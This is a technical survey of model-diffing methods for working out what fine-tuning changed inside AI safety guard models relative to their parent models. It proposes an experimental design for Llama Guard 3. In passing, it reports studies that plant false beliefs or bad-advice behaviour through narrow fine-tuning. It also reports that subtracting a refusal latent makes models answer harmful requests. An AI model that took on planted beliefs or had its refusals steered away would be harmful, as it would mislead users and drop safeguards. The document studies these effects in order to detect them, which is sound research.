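Checkpoint diffing, also called model diffing, compares the activations of two related models to find what changed inside a guard, which is hard to infer from a limit on how far its weights could have moved. A guard and its parent are convenient to compare because both usually split a text into the same tokens, so each activation in the guard has a counterpart in the parent at the same layer and position. The guard also inherits its parent's coordinates, so the two vectors can be compared directly. Unrelated models need more preparation. For example, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, which split text differently, so the method first has to align their tokens.

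*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) suggests that finding the differences between two checkpoints may also be easier than explaining a whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining and probably changes less. But fine-tuning is not always the only change between a guard and the model it comes from. Llama Guard 4, for example, has 12 billion parameters but comes from Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, according to *AprielGuard* (2025).

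### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary, like an SAE, but it learns from both models at once. Minder and colleagues credit the design to Lindsey and colleagues (2024). Applied to a guard, it would start with the same text running through the parent and the guard, which gives a pair of activations, h_P and h_G, at one layer and token. An encoder reads both and gives each latent j a single value:

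f_j = ReLU(p_j · h_P + g_j · h_G + c_j).

Here p_j and g_j are learned vectors, c_j is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent also has two decoder vectors, u_j for the parent and v_j for the guard. The crosscoder uses them to rebuild the two activations:

ĥ_P = Σ f_j u_j + b_P and ĥ_G = Σ f_j v_j + b_G.

The two models therefore share the values f_j, but the vectors can differ in length and direction. In the original version, training minimises the reconstruction errors for both models plus a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty:

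μ Σ f_j (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖).

The constant μ sets how strongly the penalty discourages using many latents.

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the guard's activations, its parent vector should shrink towards zero. The guard's share of the total length measures this:

share = ‖v_j‖ / (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖).

If a latent's vector has length 0.05 in the parent and 0.95 in the guard, its share is 0.95 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.95, so the latent is almost specific to the guard. Two vectors of equal length give 0.5. Minder and colleagues use a different formula, ½ × (1 + (‖v_j‖ − ‖u_j‖) / max(‖v_j‖, ‖u_j‖)), which gives 0.97 for the same latent. They class a latent as specific to the fine-tuned model if it scores 0.9 or higher. A latent whose guard vector is five times as long as its parent vector scores exactly 0.9 on their formula, but its share is only 0.83, so cut-offs from papers that use different formulas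 are not interchangeable.

Guards A and B from the earlier example show what these scores can miss. Guard A has the same activations as its parent, so an ideal crosscoder would give every latent a share of 0.5 and miss the new readout. In guard B, the harmful-intent feature is five times larger than in the parent, so it would count as specific to the guard by Minder and colleagues' cut-off, even though the parent computes the same feature.

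Rescaling the activations changes the result again. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which studies models trained with the help of a teacher model, divides each model's activations by a single factor so that their total variance is 1. If both features in the example vary equally and independently, this rescaling would make guard B's harmful-intent feature only 1.4 times as large as the parent's, for a share of 0.59, and its keyword feature about 18 times smaller than the parent's. The crosscoder would then suggest that guard training had mainly removed attention to keywords, whereas without rescaling it also showed an amplified harm signal.

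A share of 0.5 means that the two vectors are equally long, but they can still point in different directions. Sinha and colleagues therefore also measured the angle between them and used it to separate latents that fine-tuning had redirected from those that kept their direction.

### Latents that only look new

The L1 penalty can make a shared latent look specific to one model. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the guard and 0.2 in the parent, and the loss is half the squared reconstruction error plus μ times the length of each model's contribution. The loss is lowest when each contribution equals the true strength minus μ, or zero if that is negative. With μ = 0.25, the contribution is 0.75 for the guard and zero for the parent. The guard's share is therefore 1, although both models have the concept. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

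They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents. A shared latent with a value of 1 and a vector of length 1 in each model has a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate latents, one for each model, have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the L1 loss doesn't favour the shared version. Decoupling is especially likely to cause confusion when two models represent a concept the same way but use it on partly different texts, which is quite plausible for a guard and its parent.

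They address both problems by training the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their size. For a batch of tokens, the crosscoder ranks all latent values by f_j (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖), keeps a fixed number of the highest and sets the others to zero. This removes the penalty that pushed small parent vectors to zero, and splitting a concept across two latents now uses two of the limited active slots when one would be enough.

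But BatchTopK has the opposite bias. A shared latent that reduces each model's error by 0.6 reduces the total error by 1.2, so it can displace a guard-only latent that reduces the guard's error by 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more latents that looked specific to the chat model, but it also increased decoupling, and they found no increase in truly specific latents.

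They also developed latent scaling to check individual latents. They find the multiple β of a latent's contribution to the fine-tuned model, f_j v_j, that best fits the parent's activations. They then fit a second β to the fine-tuned model's activations and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is absent from the parent, and one near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both models.

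Suppose a latent is active on 100 tokens, and the guard represents the concept with a strength of 2 on all of them. The ratio is 0.3 if the parent represents the concept with the same strength on only 30 of those tokens, or with a strength of 0.6 on all 100. We therefore can't tell from the ratio whether the guard has learned to use an existing feature in more places or has amplified it.

Minder and colleagues find out which artefact caused a high ratio by repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the parent's activations and on the part it failed to reconstruct. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the unreconstructed part, whereas with decoupling the concept appears in the reconstruction because other latents have supplied it.

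The table shows how much the training method mattered in the experiments. A latent counts as false if it looked specific to the fine-tuned model but had a ratio above 0.6.

| Comparison | L1: specific latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: specific latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, pretrained to chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained to chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
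| Llama 3.2 1B, pretrained to chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat to medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning to further reasoning training | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The comparisons in the last two rows resemble the case of a guard, such as ShieldGemma, fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned parent. BatchTopK found no specific latents in either, but that does not mean fine-tuning changed nothing. Judged by latent scaling alone, 13 latents in the medical comparison were almost absent from the starting model (ratio below 0.2), although none reached the 0.9 cut-off.

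### What chat training changed

Minder and colleagues' most detailed results come from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. They trained the crosscoder, which has 73,728 latents, on web text and chats. In the BatchTopK version, 62,373 latents (85%) had similar lengths in the pretrained and chat models, and only 134 (0.2%) counted as specific to the chat model. So most of what a crosscoder can describe at this layer exists in both models.

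The few differences affect behaviour considerably. Minder and colleagues took the pretrained model's activations, added the chat model's contribution for selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the unaltered chat model. Using the chat model's version of every latent reduced this divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% near the beginning. Of the 3,176 latents most specific to the chat model, the top half reduced the divergence near the beginning by 50% and the bottom half by 6%.

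The crosscoder still missed much of the difference. Over full responses, swapping in only the part of the chat activations that it could not reconstruct reduced the gap slightly more than swapping in all the latents. The better results near the beginning of responses may not carry over to guards, even though guards output only a few tokens. Minder and colleagues measured those results on the second to tenth tokens and left out the first, which in a guard is the verdict.

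About 40% of the chat-specific latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the pretrained model's activations with the chat model's at only these tokens reduced the gap at least as much as the top half of the latents did. If a guard's changes are also concentrated on template tokens, a crosscoder trained on plain text would miss many of them.

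Several of the chat-specific latents concern harm. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another is active when a user says they dislike French people but not when a user asks how to build a bomb. This division resembles the harm categories in a guard's policy. Although these latents are chat-specific, the pretrained parent may already have some of the information, since the linear probes described earlier could separate safe from unsafe text using pretrained models. Chat training may make that information active in different places.

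Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders cannot distinguish a newly learned latent from an existing one that has become active on different texts. For example, their L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of latents, one apparently specific to each model, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mostly in different contexts. In these pairs, the models seem to encode the same concept almost identically but use it on different texts.

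For a guard, resolving this ambiguity would answer much of the original question. A guard-specific latent could be a new feature, an old feature with new triggers, or the result of comparing two old features. In the earlier arson example, the signal for a match between text and policy would look specific to the guard, although the parent already had both of the features being compared.

### Narrow fine-tuning

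Standard crosscoders work less well when fine-tuning teaches a model one specific thing. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that such training often makes small, rare changes to activations. Reconstructing common shared features lowers the loss more than reconstructing these changes, so the crosscoder uses most of its limited number of active latents for the shared features. A change that has a large effect on behaviour can still contribute very little to the reconstruction error.

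Their method adds a term to the loss for the difference between the models:

‖(h_G − h_P) − Σ f_j (v_j − u_j)‖².

A latent with the same vector in both models contributes nothing to the sum, so only latents whose vectors differ can reduce this error. Kassem and colleagues also reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and leave these out of the sum, so they help reconstruct each activation but not the difference between activations. The extra term has a weight of 0.005 because larger weights made the ordinary reconstructions worse.

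They also chose training text that makes the two models' differences more visible. They generated responses to 100,000 general prompts with the original model and to another 100,000 with the fine-tuned one, then ran both models on all these texts. The texts made up about 20 million of the roughly 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chats and, by default, the fine-tuning data.

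Kassem and colleagues tested ten models, each trained to have a known peculiarity. Two learned a false fact from invented documents, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. Six learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice. One learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and another acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. A method succeeded if it found a latent that met two conditions: the texts that activated it most matched the training, and adding or subtracting its vector changed the model's behaviour.

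Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder that only reserved some shared latents succeeded on six. BatchTopK succeeded on four with 400 active latents and on four or five with 200 (the paper gives both figures). These results support the claim that ordinary crosscoders can miss narrow changes, though there is some room for judgement in choosing texts and steered responses that fit a known training topic. In a separate comparison, a language model guessed the training topic from the selected latent's texts and its effects on responses. Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as an interactive method on three of the four types of training, but worse on the model with a preference for cats.

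In the models trained on bad advice, one latent made harmful responses more common and another controlled refusal. Adding the refusal latent made the models refuse harmless questions too, and subtracting it made them answer harmful ones. Although the training data contained only bad advice, the training also changed a mechanism for refusing.

Adding the latents also worked on the original models. The original model normally disagreed that professional bakers recommend a 450°F oven for cakes, but endorsed the claim when the researchers added the cake latent. Kassem and colleagues interpret similar results for bad advice as evidence that the original model was already capable of giving it. They may be right, but the test shows only that the model's later layers respond to the added vector. The original model might never produce a similar vector from ordinary text, so researchers would also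 have to look for one in the model's own activations.

To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the shares stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. The shares for fine-tuned models may not be much further from one half. In a run without the fine-tuning data, the highest value they report is 52.5, presumably a percentage, which they call comparable to the values with that data. At a share of 0.525, the fine-tuned model's vector is only about 1.1 times as long as the original's. A latent with that share ranks first in the run, but its share is far below the 0.95 of a latent that is nearly specific to the guard model.

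The directions of the vectors differed more. Their cosines across the dictionary centred on about 0.2, with many near zero, so vectors of almost equal length often pointed in different directions. Kassem and colleagues do not report this cosine for the two identical copies, so it is hard to know whether fine-tuning changed the directions or the method produces different vectors even for the same model.

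### The average difference on unrelated text

Researchers can also compare checkpoints without training a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, the Activation Difference Lens, which runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, it subtracts the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's, then averages the differences at each position across the samples.

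The researchers interpret these five average vectors in three ways. A logit lens turns a vector directly into words. Patchscope inserts it into the model while the model reads a prompt that repeats words, and records which word the model predicts next. Steering adds the vector throughout the model's response to an ordinary request. In one steering example, a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking wrote about cakes when asked for a joke involving a barista and a quantum physicist.

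They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using the same four types of training as Kassem and colleagues. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words from Patchscope were relevant to the training, depending on the model and type of training. They then gave the results to a language-model agent to work out what the fine-tuning was for. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the general subject.

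| Information available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| No lens results, 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

The traces were still readable when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the pretrained model it came from, even though that difference also included chat training. This is encouraging for guards fine-tuned from models that had only been pretrained. However, ordinary chat training alone left little or no trace, and training on a somewhat broader specialist domain left a partial one.

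The researchers attribute the strong traces to overfitting. If all the training texts concern baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss on every text. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the average-difference direction with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning texts rose in all three models. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two models, so the constant push had been harming their predictions there. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it rose slightly, by about as much as when they replaced activations along comparison directions.

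The researchers mixed up to 80,000 samples of ordinary text into a training set of 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding 4,000 samples greatly reduced the traces of fine-tuning, and with 40,000 the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The added text also made the models less likely to believe the false fact, especially Llama 3.2 1B. A weak trace can therefore mean that the training data was broad, that the model learned less, or both.

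### Which method suits a guard?

Guard training is narrow in format, since all the examples use much the same template and end with one of a few labels, but the texts cover a broad range of subjects and include harmless material. The Activation Difference Lens would probably detect what the examples have in common, perhaps as words such as "safe" or "policy". This would confirm that the model is a guard, which researchers already know, but not explain how it recognises harm. The lens might also detect nothing, because it uses the first few tokens of plain text and the guard learned its task from text in a template.

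The same arithmetic could be more useful with moderation prompts. Researchers could measure the average shift from parent to guard at the verdict position, separately for harmful and harmless texts. Suppose that, along one direction, the parent averages 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones, and the guard averages 14 and 10. The shifts are 13 and 10. Their average, 11.5, mostly reflects a change common to all moderation prompts, while the difference between them, 3, is how much the gap between harmful and harmless texts widened. Repeating this with different policies would show whether the widening depends on the policy. The lens paper does not include this test.

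Delta-Crosscoder looks like the better choice for a guard fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned model, since a standard crosscoder found no model-specific latents after comparable fine-tuning on medical and reasoning data. Delta-Crosscoder's training text would need adapting, because Kassem and colleagues rely on long responses from both models and a guard writes only a few words. Moderation prompts in the guard's template could provide the missing contrast between the models. Access to the guard's original training data may not matter much, because leaving out the fine-tuning data did not noticeably change the results in the two cases they tested.

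When the parent is only pretrained, the changes are larger and a BatchTopK crosscoder with latent scaling may be enough. But it is then harder to separate the effects of guard training from those of learning to follow instructions in general. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* suggests a way to do this by training one crosscoder on three models: the original student, the trained student and the teacher. For guards, the three models could be the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, its Instruct version and Llama Guard 3 8B. Latents present in both fine-tuned models but not in the pretrained one would probably reflect instruction following or general safety training, while latents found only in Llama Guard would be better candidates for changes specific to moderation.

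All these comparisons used one layer or a few neighbouring ones, usually near the middle of the network. If fine-tuning changed only a guard's later layers, as it changed only the readout in guard A, the guard would look identical to its parent at the layers compared. Training crosscoders at several depths would reduce this risk and show where the two models begin to differ. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows a model through pretraining and uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each latent affects the correct answer. Applying this method to the guard's verdict would help researchers choose which of the many changed latents to test by intervention.

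### Diffing on guard models so far

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a crosscoder comparison of a guard model with its parent. Fang and colleagues did not match latents between Qwen3Guard and Qwen3, and none of Chopra's fine-tuned models was a guard.

Two other studies are related, but neither compares a guard model with its base model. *SAFER* (2025) examines a reward model, which scores responses and so resembles a guard more than a chat model does. It uses an SAE to find the latents whose activations differ most between preferred and rejected responses, then has GPT-4o rate how relevant they are to safety. This shows what distinguishes the responses inside one model, but not what training added to that model. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) compares a vision-language model before and after fine-tuning on images related to threats. It ranks SAE latents by how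 much their activation rose and examines the top 1,000. That model answers users rather than classifying their messages.

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders to compare the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with its chat version. Llama Guard 3 8B was fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so researchers could substitute the guard for the chat model and keep most of the procedure. Minder and colleagues found that the two Llama models represent some template tokens very differently, and replaced those tokens with ordinary ones. That choice would be harder with a guard, because its verdict may depend on the exact template. Keeping the original tokens could fill the crosscoder's dictionary with differences caused by markers the pretrained model has had little training on, while replacing them could disturb the behaviour under study. Researchers could run the comparison both ways, checking each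 time that the guard still classifies correctly, to see which latents depend on the choice of tokens.

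## Testing which differences cause the guard's verdicts

A latent that appears only in a guard may not affect its verdicts. To find out, researchers have to change the latent, or the layer or weights behind it, and see whether the verdict changes. Feng and colleagues did this in guard models. Other researchers have swapped parts between a model and its fine-tuned version, which tests more directly what fine-tuning changed, but they have not done this with guards.

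### Copying activations between models

Cross-model activation patching runs the same prompt through two checkpoints and copies an activation from one into the other, whereas ordinary activation patching copies an activation between two prompts in one model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) introduced the method to explain why fine-tuning Llama 7B on arithmetic had made it better at tracking objects. Each prompt puts seven objects in seven lettered boxes ("The apple is in box F") and ends with a sentence to complete, such as "Box F contains the". Llama 7B got 66% of these right, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%.

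In Llama 7B, 72 attention heads reproduced the model's accuracy when the outputs of all other heads were replaced with averages. The same 72 heads reached 72% to 73% accuracy in the models fine-tuned on arithmetic, so most of the old mechanism had survived fine-tuning and worked better than before. Some of these heads detect the position of the right object in the list, others pass that position to the end of the prompt, and a final group uses it to fetch the object's name.

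Prakash and colleagues then copied the output of one group of heads at a time from a fine-tuned model into Llama 7B. Copying the fetching heads' output raised Llama 7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, and copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably. They conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism.

However, the patching doesn't show which heads fine-tuning improved. The fetching heads come last, so one with unchanged weights would still give better output if the earlier heads supplied better positions. *Weight Patching* (2026) addresses this by copying a component's weights between models instead of its activations. If copying a head's output into the parent produces the guard's verdict but copying its weights does not, the head probably only passes on a change made elsewhere.

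### How much of the difference a patch recovers

For a guard, the most useful quantity to measure is the gap between harmful and harmless texts. As before, let d be the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe". The gap is the average d for harmful texts minus the average d for matched harmless ones. The recovery from copying guard activations into the parent is

recovery = (patched − base) / (guard − base).

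If the gap is 0.5 in the base model, 3.5 in the guard and 2.9 in the patched base model, the recovery is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. Measuring d on harmful texts alone could be misleading, because a patch that added 3 to d for every text would make the base model answer "unsafe" more often, but the gap would stay at 0.5 and the recovery would be 0.

*Test, then Route* (2026) uses the same ratio for patches between two prompts in one model. It also counts an answer as flipped only if the two possible answers have a combined probability of at least 0.3, which excludes patches that only disrupt the output. This check matters for a pretrained parent, which may give "safe" and "unsafe" very little probability even before patching.

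The reverse patch replaces the guard's activations with the base model's to test whether the guard depends on its own. If this lowers the guard's gap only from 3.5 to 3.2, the gap depends little on the replaced activations, even though patching them into the base model gave a recovery of 0.8.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, ran both tests on three instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B, after fine-tuning them with LoRA on 12 narrow tasks. They exchanged keys and values, the vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens, between each original model and its fine-tuned version. Copying them from the fine-tuned model into the original usually made the original follow a trained convention, such as always replying in German, and copying them the other way usually removed the convention. Trained skills, such as converting text into a structured record, mostly did not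 transfer. A guard learns both a convention, answering "safe" or "unsafe", and a skill, judging a text against a policy.

Most of the effect came from a few tokens that had been the same in every training example, such as those of the chat template. A guard's template also repeats in every example, so its fixed tokens are obvious candidates to test. But Loos and Eberle found that models relied less on the keys and values stored at such repeated tokens after full fine-tuning or training at a higher learning rate. Some patches also damaged the output. On one task, when the fine-tuned models used the original model's keys and values throughout, 17% to 41% of their replies became repetitive loops.

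### When two models use different coordinates

A patch can fail even when both models compute the same thing. In the earlier example, rotating guard A changed its activations from (x1, x2) to (−x2, x1) without changing its scores. Copying the rotated activations into the original guard A, whose readout weights are (1, 0.2), gives a score of −x2 + 0.2·x1. The harmful request then scores 0.2 instead of 1, and the Python question scores −1 instead of 0.2. A researcher who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that the two guards detect harm in different ways.

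Copying activations from a guard into its parent can fail because the two models represent the same information in different directions or at different scales. This mismatch is less likely than between unrelated models, but fine-tuning can still rotate or rescale some directions. Prakash and colleagues remark that activations from their fine-tuned models worked in Llama 7B even though the models could have differed in this way. A successful patch is therefore more informative than a failed one. After a failure, researchers could find the rotation that best maps the guard's activations onto the parent's and apply it before copying. They should fit it on ordinary text without harm labels, because a flexible map trained on harmful and harmless examples could learn to classify them itself.

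Copying an activation from one checkpoint into another can also disturb the model regardless of what the activation contains. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by also copying activations that the other checkpoint computed for the same input. Suppose the parent gives the Python question a d of −1. Copying in the guard's activations for that same question raises d to −0.4, and copying in the guard's activations for the question about killing a business rival raises it to 2. Of the total increase of 3, copying between checkpoints accounts for 0.6 and the harmful content for the remaining 2.4.

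### Grafting late layers onto early ones

Layer grafting runs a prompt through the early layers of one checkpoint and the late layers of the other. A guard and its parent give four combinations, counting the two unmodified models. The table gives made-up gaps for two cases.

| Early layers | Late layers | Late change works alone | Late change needs the early one |
|---|---|---|---|
| parent | parent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
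| guard | parent | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| parent | guard | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| guard | guard | 3.5 | 3.5 |

When the early layers come from the guard, replacing the parent's late layers with the guard's adds 2.9 in both cases. When the early layers come from the parent, the same swap adds 2.7 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The difference between these two effects, called the interaction, is 0.2 in the first case, where the guard's late layers mostly use what the parent already computed. It is 2.7 in the second, where the late layers depend on something new in the guard's early layers.

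*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) applied this test to models fine-tuned from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which is also the parent of Llama Guard 3 8B. The late layers of OpenMath2, a mathematics model, raised the preference for its target answers by 3.43 logits even when they received the parent's early activations, and the interaction was close to zero. Models trained to follow instructions depended heavily on their own early layers. Because models from the same parent showed both patterns, Llama Guard 3 could show either one.

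Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested grafts at several depths on a task that resembles the guard problem. The models had to say whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Linear probes on the pretrained models separated true from false statements perfectly, but some of the models' own answers did not. Laubrock measured the answers' sensitivity, a score derived from AUROC that is 0 at chance and negative when a model ranks the texts the wrong way round. Supervised fine-tuning raised it from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus 1.5 8B, a model with 32 layers. The grafts combined the pretrained model's lower layers with the fine-tuned model's upper layers:

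| Pretrained layers at the bottom | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 8 | 4.15 |
| 12 | 1.33 |
| 16 | −0.94 |

Together, the two grafts place the change mainly between layers 9 and 16. The graft with 8 pretrained layers suggests that fine-tuning taught the model to use existing activations differently, while the graft with 16 suggests that the upper layers needed new activations from below. Each conclusion is correct for the layer where that graft was cut.

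Laubrock also copied activations at selected tokens to find which part of the prompt accounted for the improvement. In OLMo 2 7B, copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone recovered 82% of the improvement at layer 12. In Apertus, this never recovered more than 23%, but copying the activations for the tokens after the statement recovered 96% at layer 10. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encoded the statement, whereas in Apertus it had mainly changed how the model processed the tokens that followed. This difference was not visible in the models' answers, which had improved in a similar way, or in probes on the last token, which were perfect before and after fine-tuning.

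Grafted models do not always behave like something between the two models they combine. When Laubrock asked models whether German textbook summaries were written by a human or an AI, 10 of 36 grafts had a sensitivity reliably outside the range of the two original models. In one of these grafts, the fine-tuned model's early layers changed sensitivity almost twice as much as the whole fine-tuned model did. On factual statements, where fine-tuning had hardly any effect, only one of 28 grafts fell reliably outside the range. This suggests that grafting does not damage judgements in general, but the textbook judgements were near chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts.

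Copying all activations at one layer is the same operation as grafting at that layer, so agreement between their results is a check on the software, not a second piece of evidence.

### Scaling the weight difference

Instead of replacing whole layers, researchers can move gradually from the parent's weights to the guard's:

W(α) = W_parent + α(W_guard − W_parent).

Scaling the whole change from safety training by a factor α gives the parent model at α = 0 and the guard at α = 1. The gap can then be plotted against α. Jain and colleagues scaled one part of the change in this way.

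The shape of the curve indicates whether changes in different places depend on each other. Guards A and B each changed only one stage of the computation, so at α = 0.5 both give the harmful request a score of 0.6, halfway between the parent's 0.2 and the guard's 1. If a guard's middle layers instead write a new signal with strength α and its late layers read it with strength α, the effect on the score is proportional to α², so half the weight change gives only a quarter of the effect. The four grafts detect this same dependence as an interaction.

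The curve cannot distinguish a new readout from amplification, because guards A and B give the same straight line. Thresholds and normalisation inside a transformer can also bend the curve, even when the layers do not depend on each other. Using logits avoids the extra bend caused by converting them into probabilities. Scaling the early and late layers separately would show where a bend comes from.

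A weight difference learned from one version of a model may also work when added to another. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) trained updates on pretrained models with invented documents, then added them to the instruction-tuned versions, mostly with α = 1. In Llama 3.3 70B, this produced slightly stronger belief in the invented companies and people than training the instruction-tuned model directly (97.8% against 94.8%). But a score for the behaviour described in the documents rose only from 27.2 to 42.5, compared with 74.6 after direct training. If adding Llama Guard 3's weight difference to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced a working guard, the change would not depend on details of the pretrained parent. If it failed, the reason might only be that chat training had changed the layers that the guard's update relies on.

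### Removing and adding latents

Researchers can test a single crosscoder latent by removing its contribution from the guard. They replace the activation h with h − f·v, where f is the latent's value and v is its vector in the guard. They can also steer the guard by adding v to activations where the latent is inactive.

Most candidate latents may have no effect on the guard's verdicts. Kassem and colleagues tested the three latents with the largest relative length in each fine-tuned model, and in most cases only the top one had a systematic effect on behaviour. In the models trained on bad advice, adding the main latent to the original model strongly increased harmful answers, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced them less. Similarly, removing a latent from a guard might not change its verdict, even if adding that latent to the base model is enough to produce the same verdict.

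Removing anything large may harm the model, so the effect of removing a latent needs a comparison. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) makes such a comparison between whole layers. It patches the five layers whose activations a system prompt changed most, according to CKA, then the five it changed least, and requires the first five to have a larger effect. Researchers could similarly compare removing a guard-specific latent with removing shared latents that have the same average contribution to the activations. If removing the guard-specific latent cut the gap from 3.5 to 2.3 and removing shared ones cut it to 3.3, about 1.0 of the 1.2 drop would be specific to that latent.

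Testing what causes a guard's verdict at the token where it gives that verdict is nearly circular. In Laubrock's fine-tuned models, the direction that separated true from false statements at the last token coincided with the direction along which the models' answers varied. Steering along it changed the answers, but this mostly confirmed that the answer was already determined by that point. A latent at a guard's last token might likewise represent the verdict "unsafe". Latents active on the user's words are better candidates for what the guard detects.

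### A design for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Guard 3

Both models should receive the same tokens, which are Llama Guard 3's full template, including its policy and closing instruction. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) notes that this template has no system role and requires user and assistant turns to alternate, so the test conversations must fit that pattern. The gap in d is the quantity to explain in both models. Researchers should also record the combined probability of the two verdict words.

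The same messages should then go through both models as plain text, without the guard's template. This comparison should use only probes and crosscoders, because there is no verdict to explain. A difference that appears only with the template is more likely to concern how the guard performs its task.

Each harmful prompt needs a harmless partner with the same keywords and number of tokens, like the questions about killing a rival and killing a process. Some pairs should instead match a harmful request in mild language with a harmless one that sounds alarming. Every pair should also run under two policies, one that lists only the relevant category and one that lists only an irrelevant one. Inan and colleagues listed one category at a time to get a separate score for each.

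Laubrock's results are a good reason to test many layers, since patching only at layers 8 and 16 would have missed the peak at layer 12 in OLMo 2. Llama 3.1 8B also has 32 layers, so the same depths would work, which are every second layer up to 16 and every fourth layer after that. At each depth, researchers could copy activations for the policy, the message, the tokens after it and the last token alone, in both directions. That makes 96 patches, or 57,600 runs for 300 pairs of prompts, which is manageable for a model of this size. Researchers should use half of the pairs to choose layers and latents, and the other half to measure their effects.

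It would also help to check whether the guard's mistakes come from features of its base model. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B to recognise AI-written news, and the model then ranked short chat messages the wrong way round. Over 300 messages, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a probe for AI-written news that Laubrock had fitted to the base model. The correlation was 0.04 for a model trained on random labels, and 0.32 when a classifier using only words and word pairs replaced the probe. If Llama Guard 3's errors on unfamiliar prompts followed a harm probe fitted to Llama 3.1 8B just as closely, the guard would probably be using the base model's features, even where they mislead.

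### Control models

These tests cannot show which differences come from learning to detect harm, because Llama Guard 3 differs from its parent in everything that training changed. To find out, researchers would also need to train their own guard from Llama 3.1 8B, for example on WildGuardMix, and control models with the same training settings and number of training steps.

One control would be a model fine-tuned from the same parent on a neutral task in the same format, such as checking messages against a list of topics like sport and cooking. Any difference from the parent that this model shares with the guard comes from something other than learning about harm, possibly from learning the template, the short answers or the general skill of comparing a text with a list. The guard may still use that skill to reach its verdicts, so researchers should label these differences as general to moderation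 prompts rather than discard them.

Another control would be a model fine-tuned on the guard's own training texts with the labels shuffled. It rules out changes that come from reading harmful text and answering with the verdict words without learning a valid connection between them. In Laubrock's study, fine-tuning with about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts gave a sensitivity of 4.28 on new texts, compared with 0.13 for random labels and 0.04 for an unrelated question about the texts' topic. Only correct labels taught the task, but random labels also changed the model's internals. On textbook summaries, moving probes between the base and fine-tuned models reduced sensitivity at the last token by 1.19 points with correct labels and 0.97 with random ones. Without the random-label control, one might have attributed the whole 1.19-point drop to learning the judgement.

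Retraining the guard with a different random seed shows how much two equally good guards differ. A difference from the parent that appears in only one of them is not necessary for the behaviour. The threshold can be particularly unstable when the labels carry no information. Among Laubrock's three runs with random labels, the preferred answer ranged from "AI" to a strong lean towards "human". The shuffled-label control therefore also needs several seeds.

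### Expected patterns

Based on the examples and studies above, the table predicts what each possible result of guard training should look like if it occurs alone.

| Result | Probes | Attributions | Crosscoder latents | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New readout | The parent's harm probe works on the guard up to the late layers | Word scores change, and among components mainly the late ones | Mostly shared, with similar vectors | Guard's late layers work on the parent's early ones; copying earlier activations has little effect |
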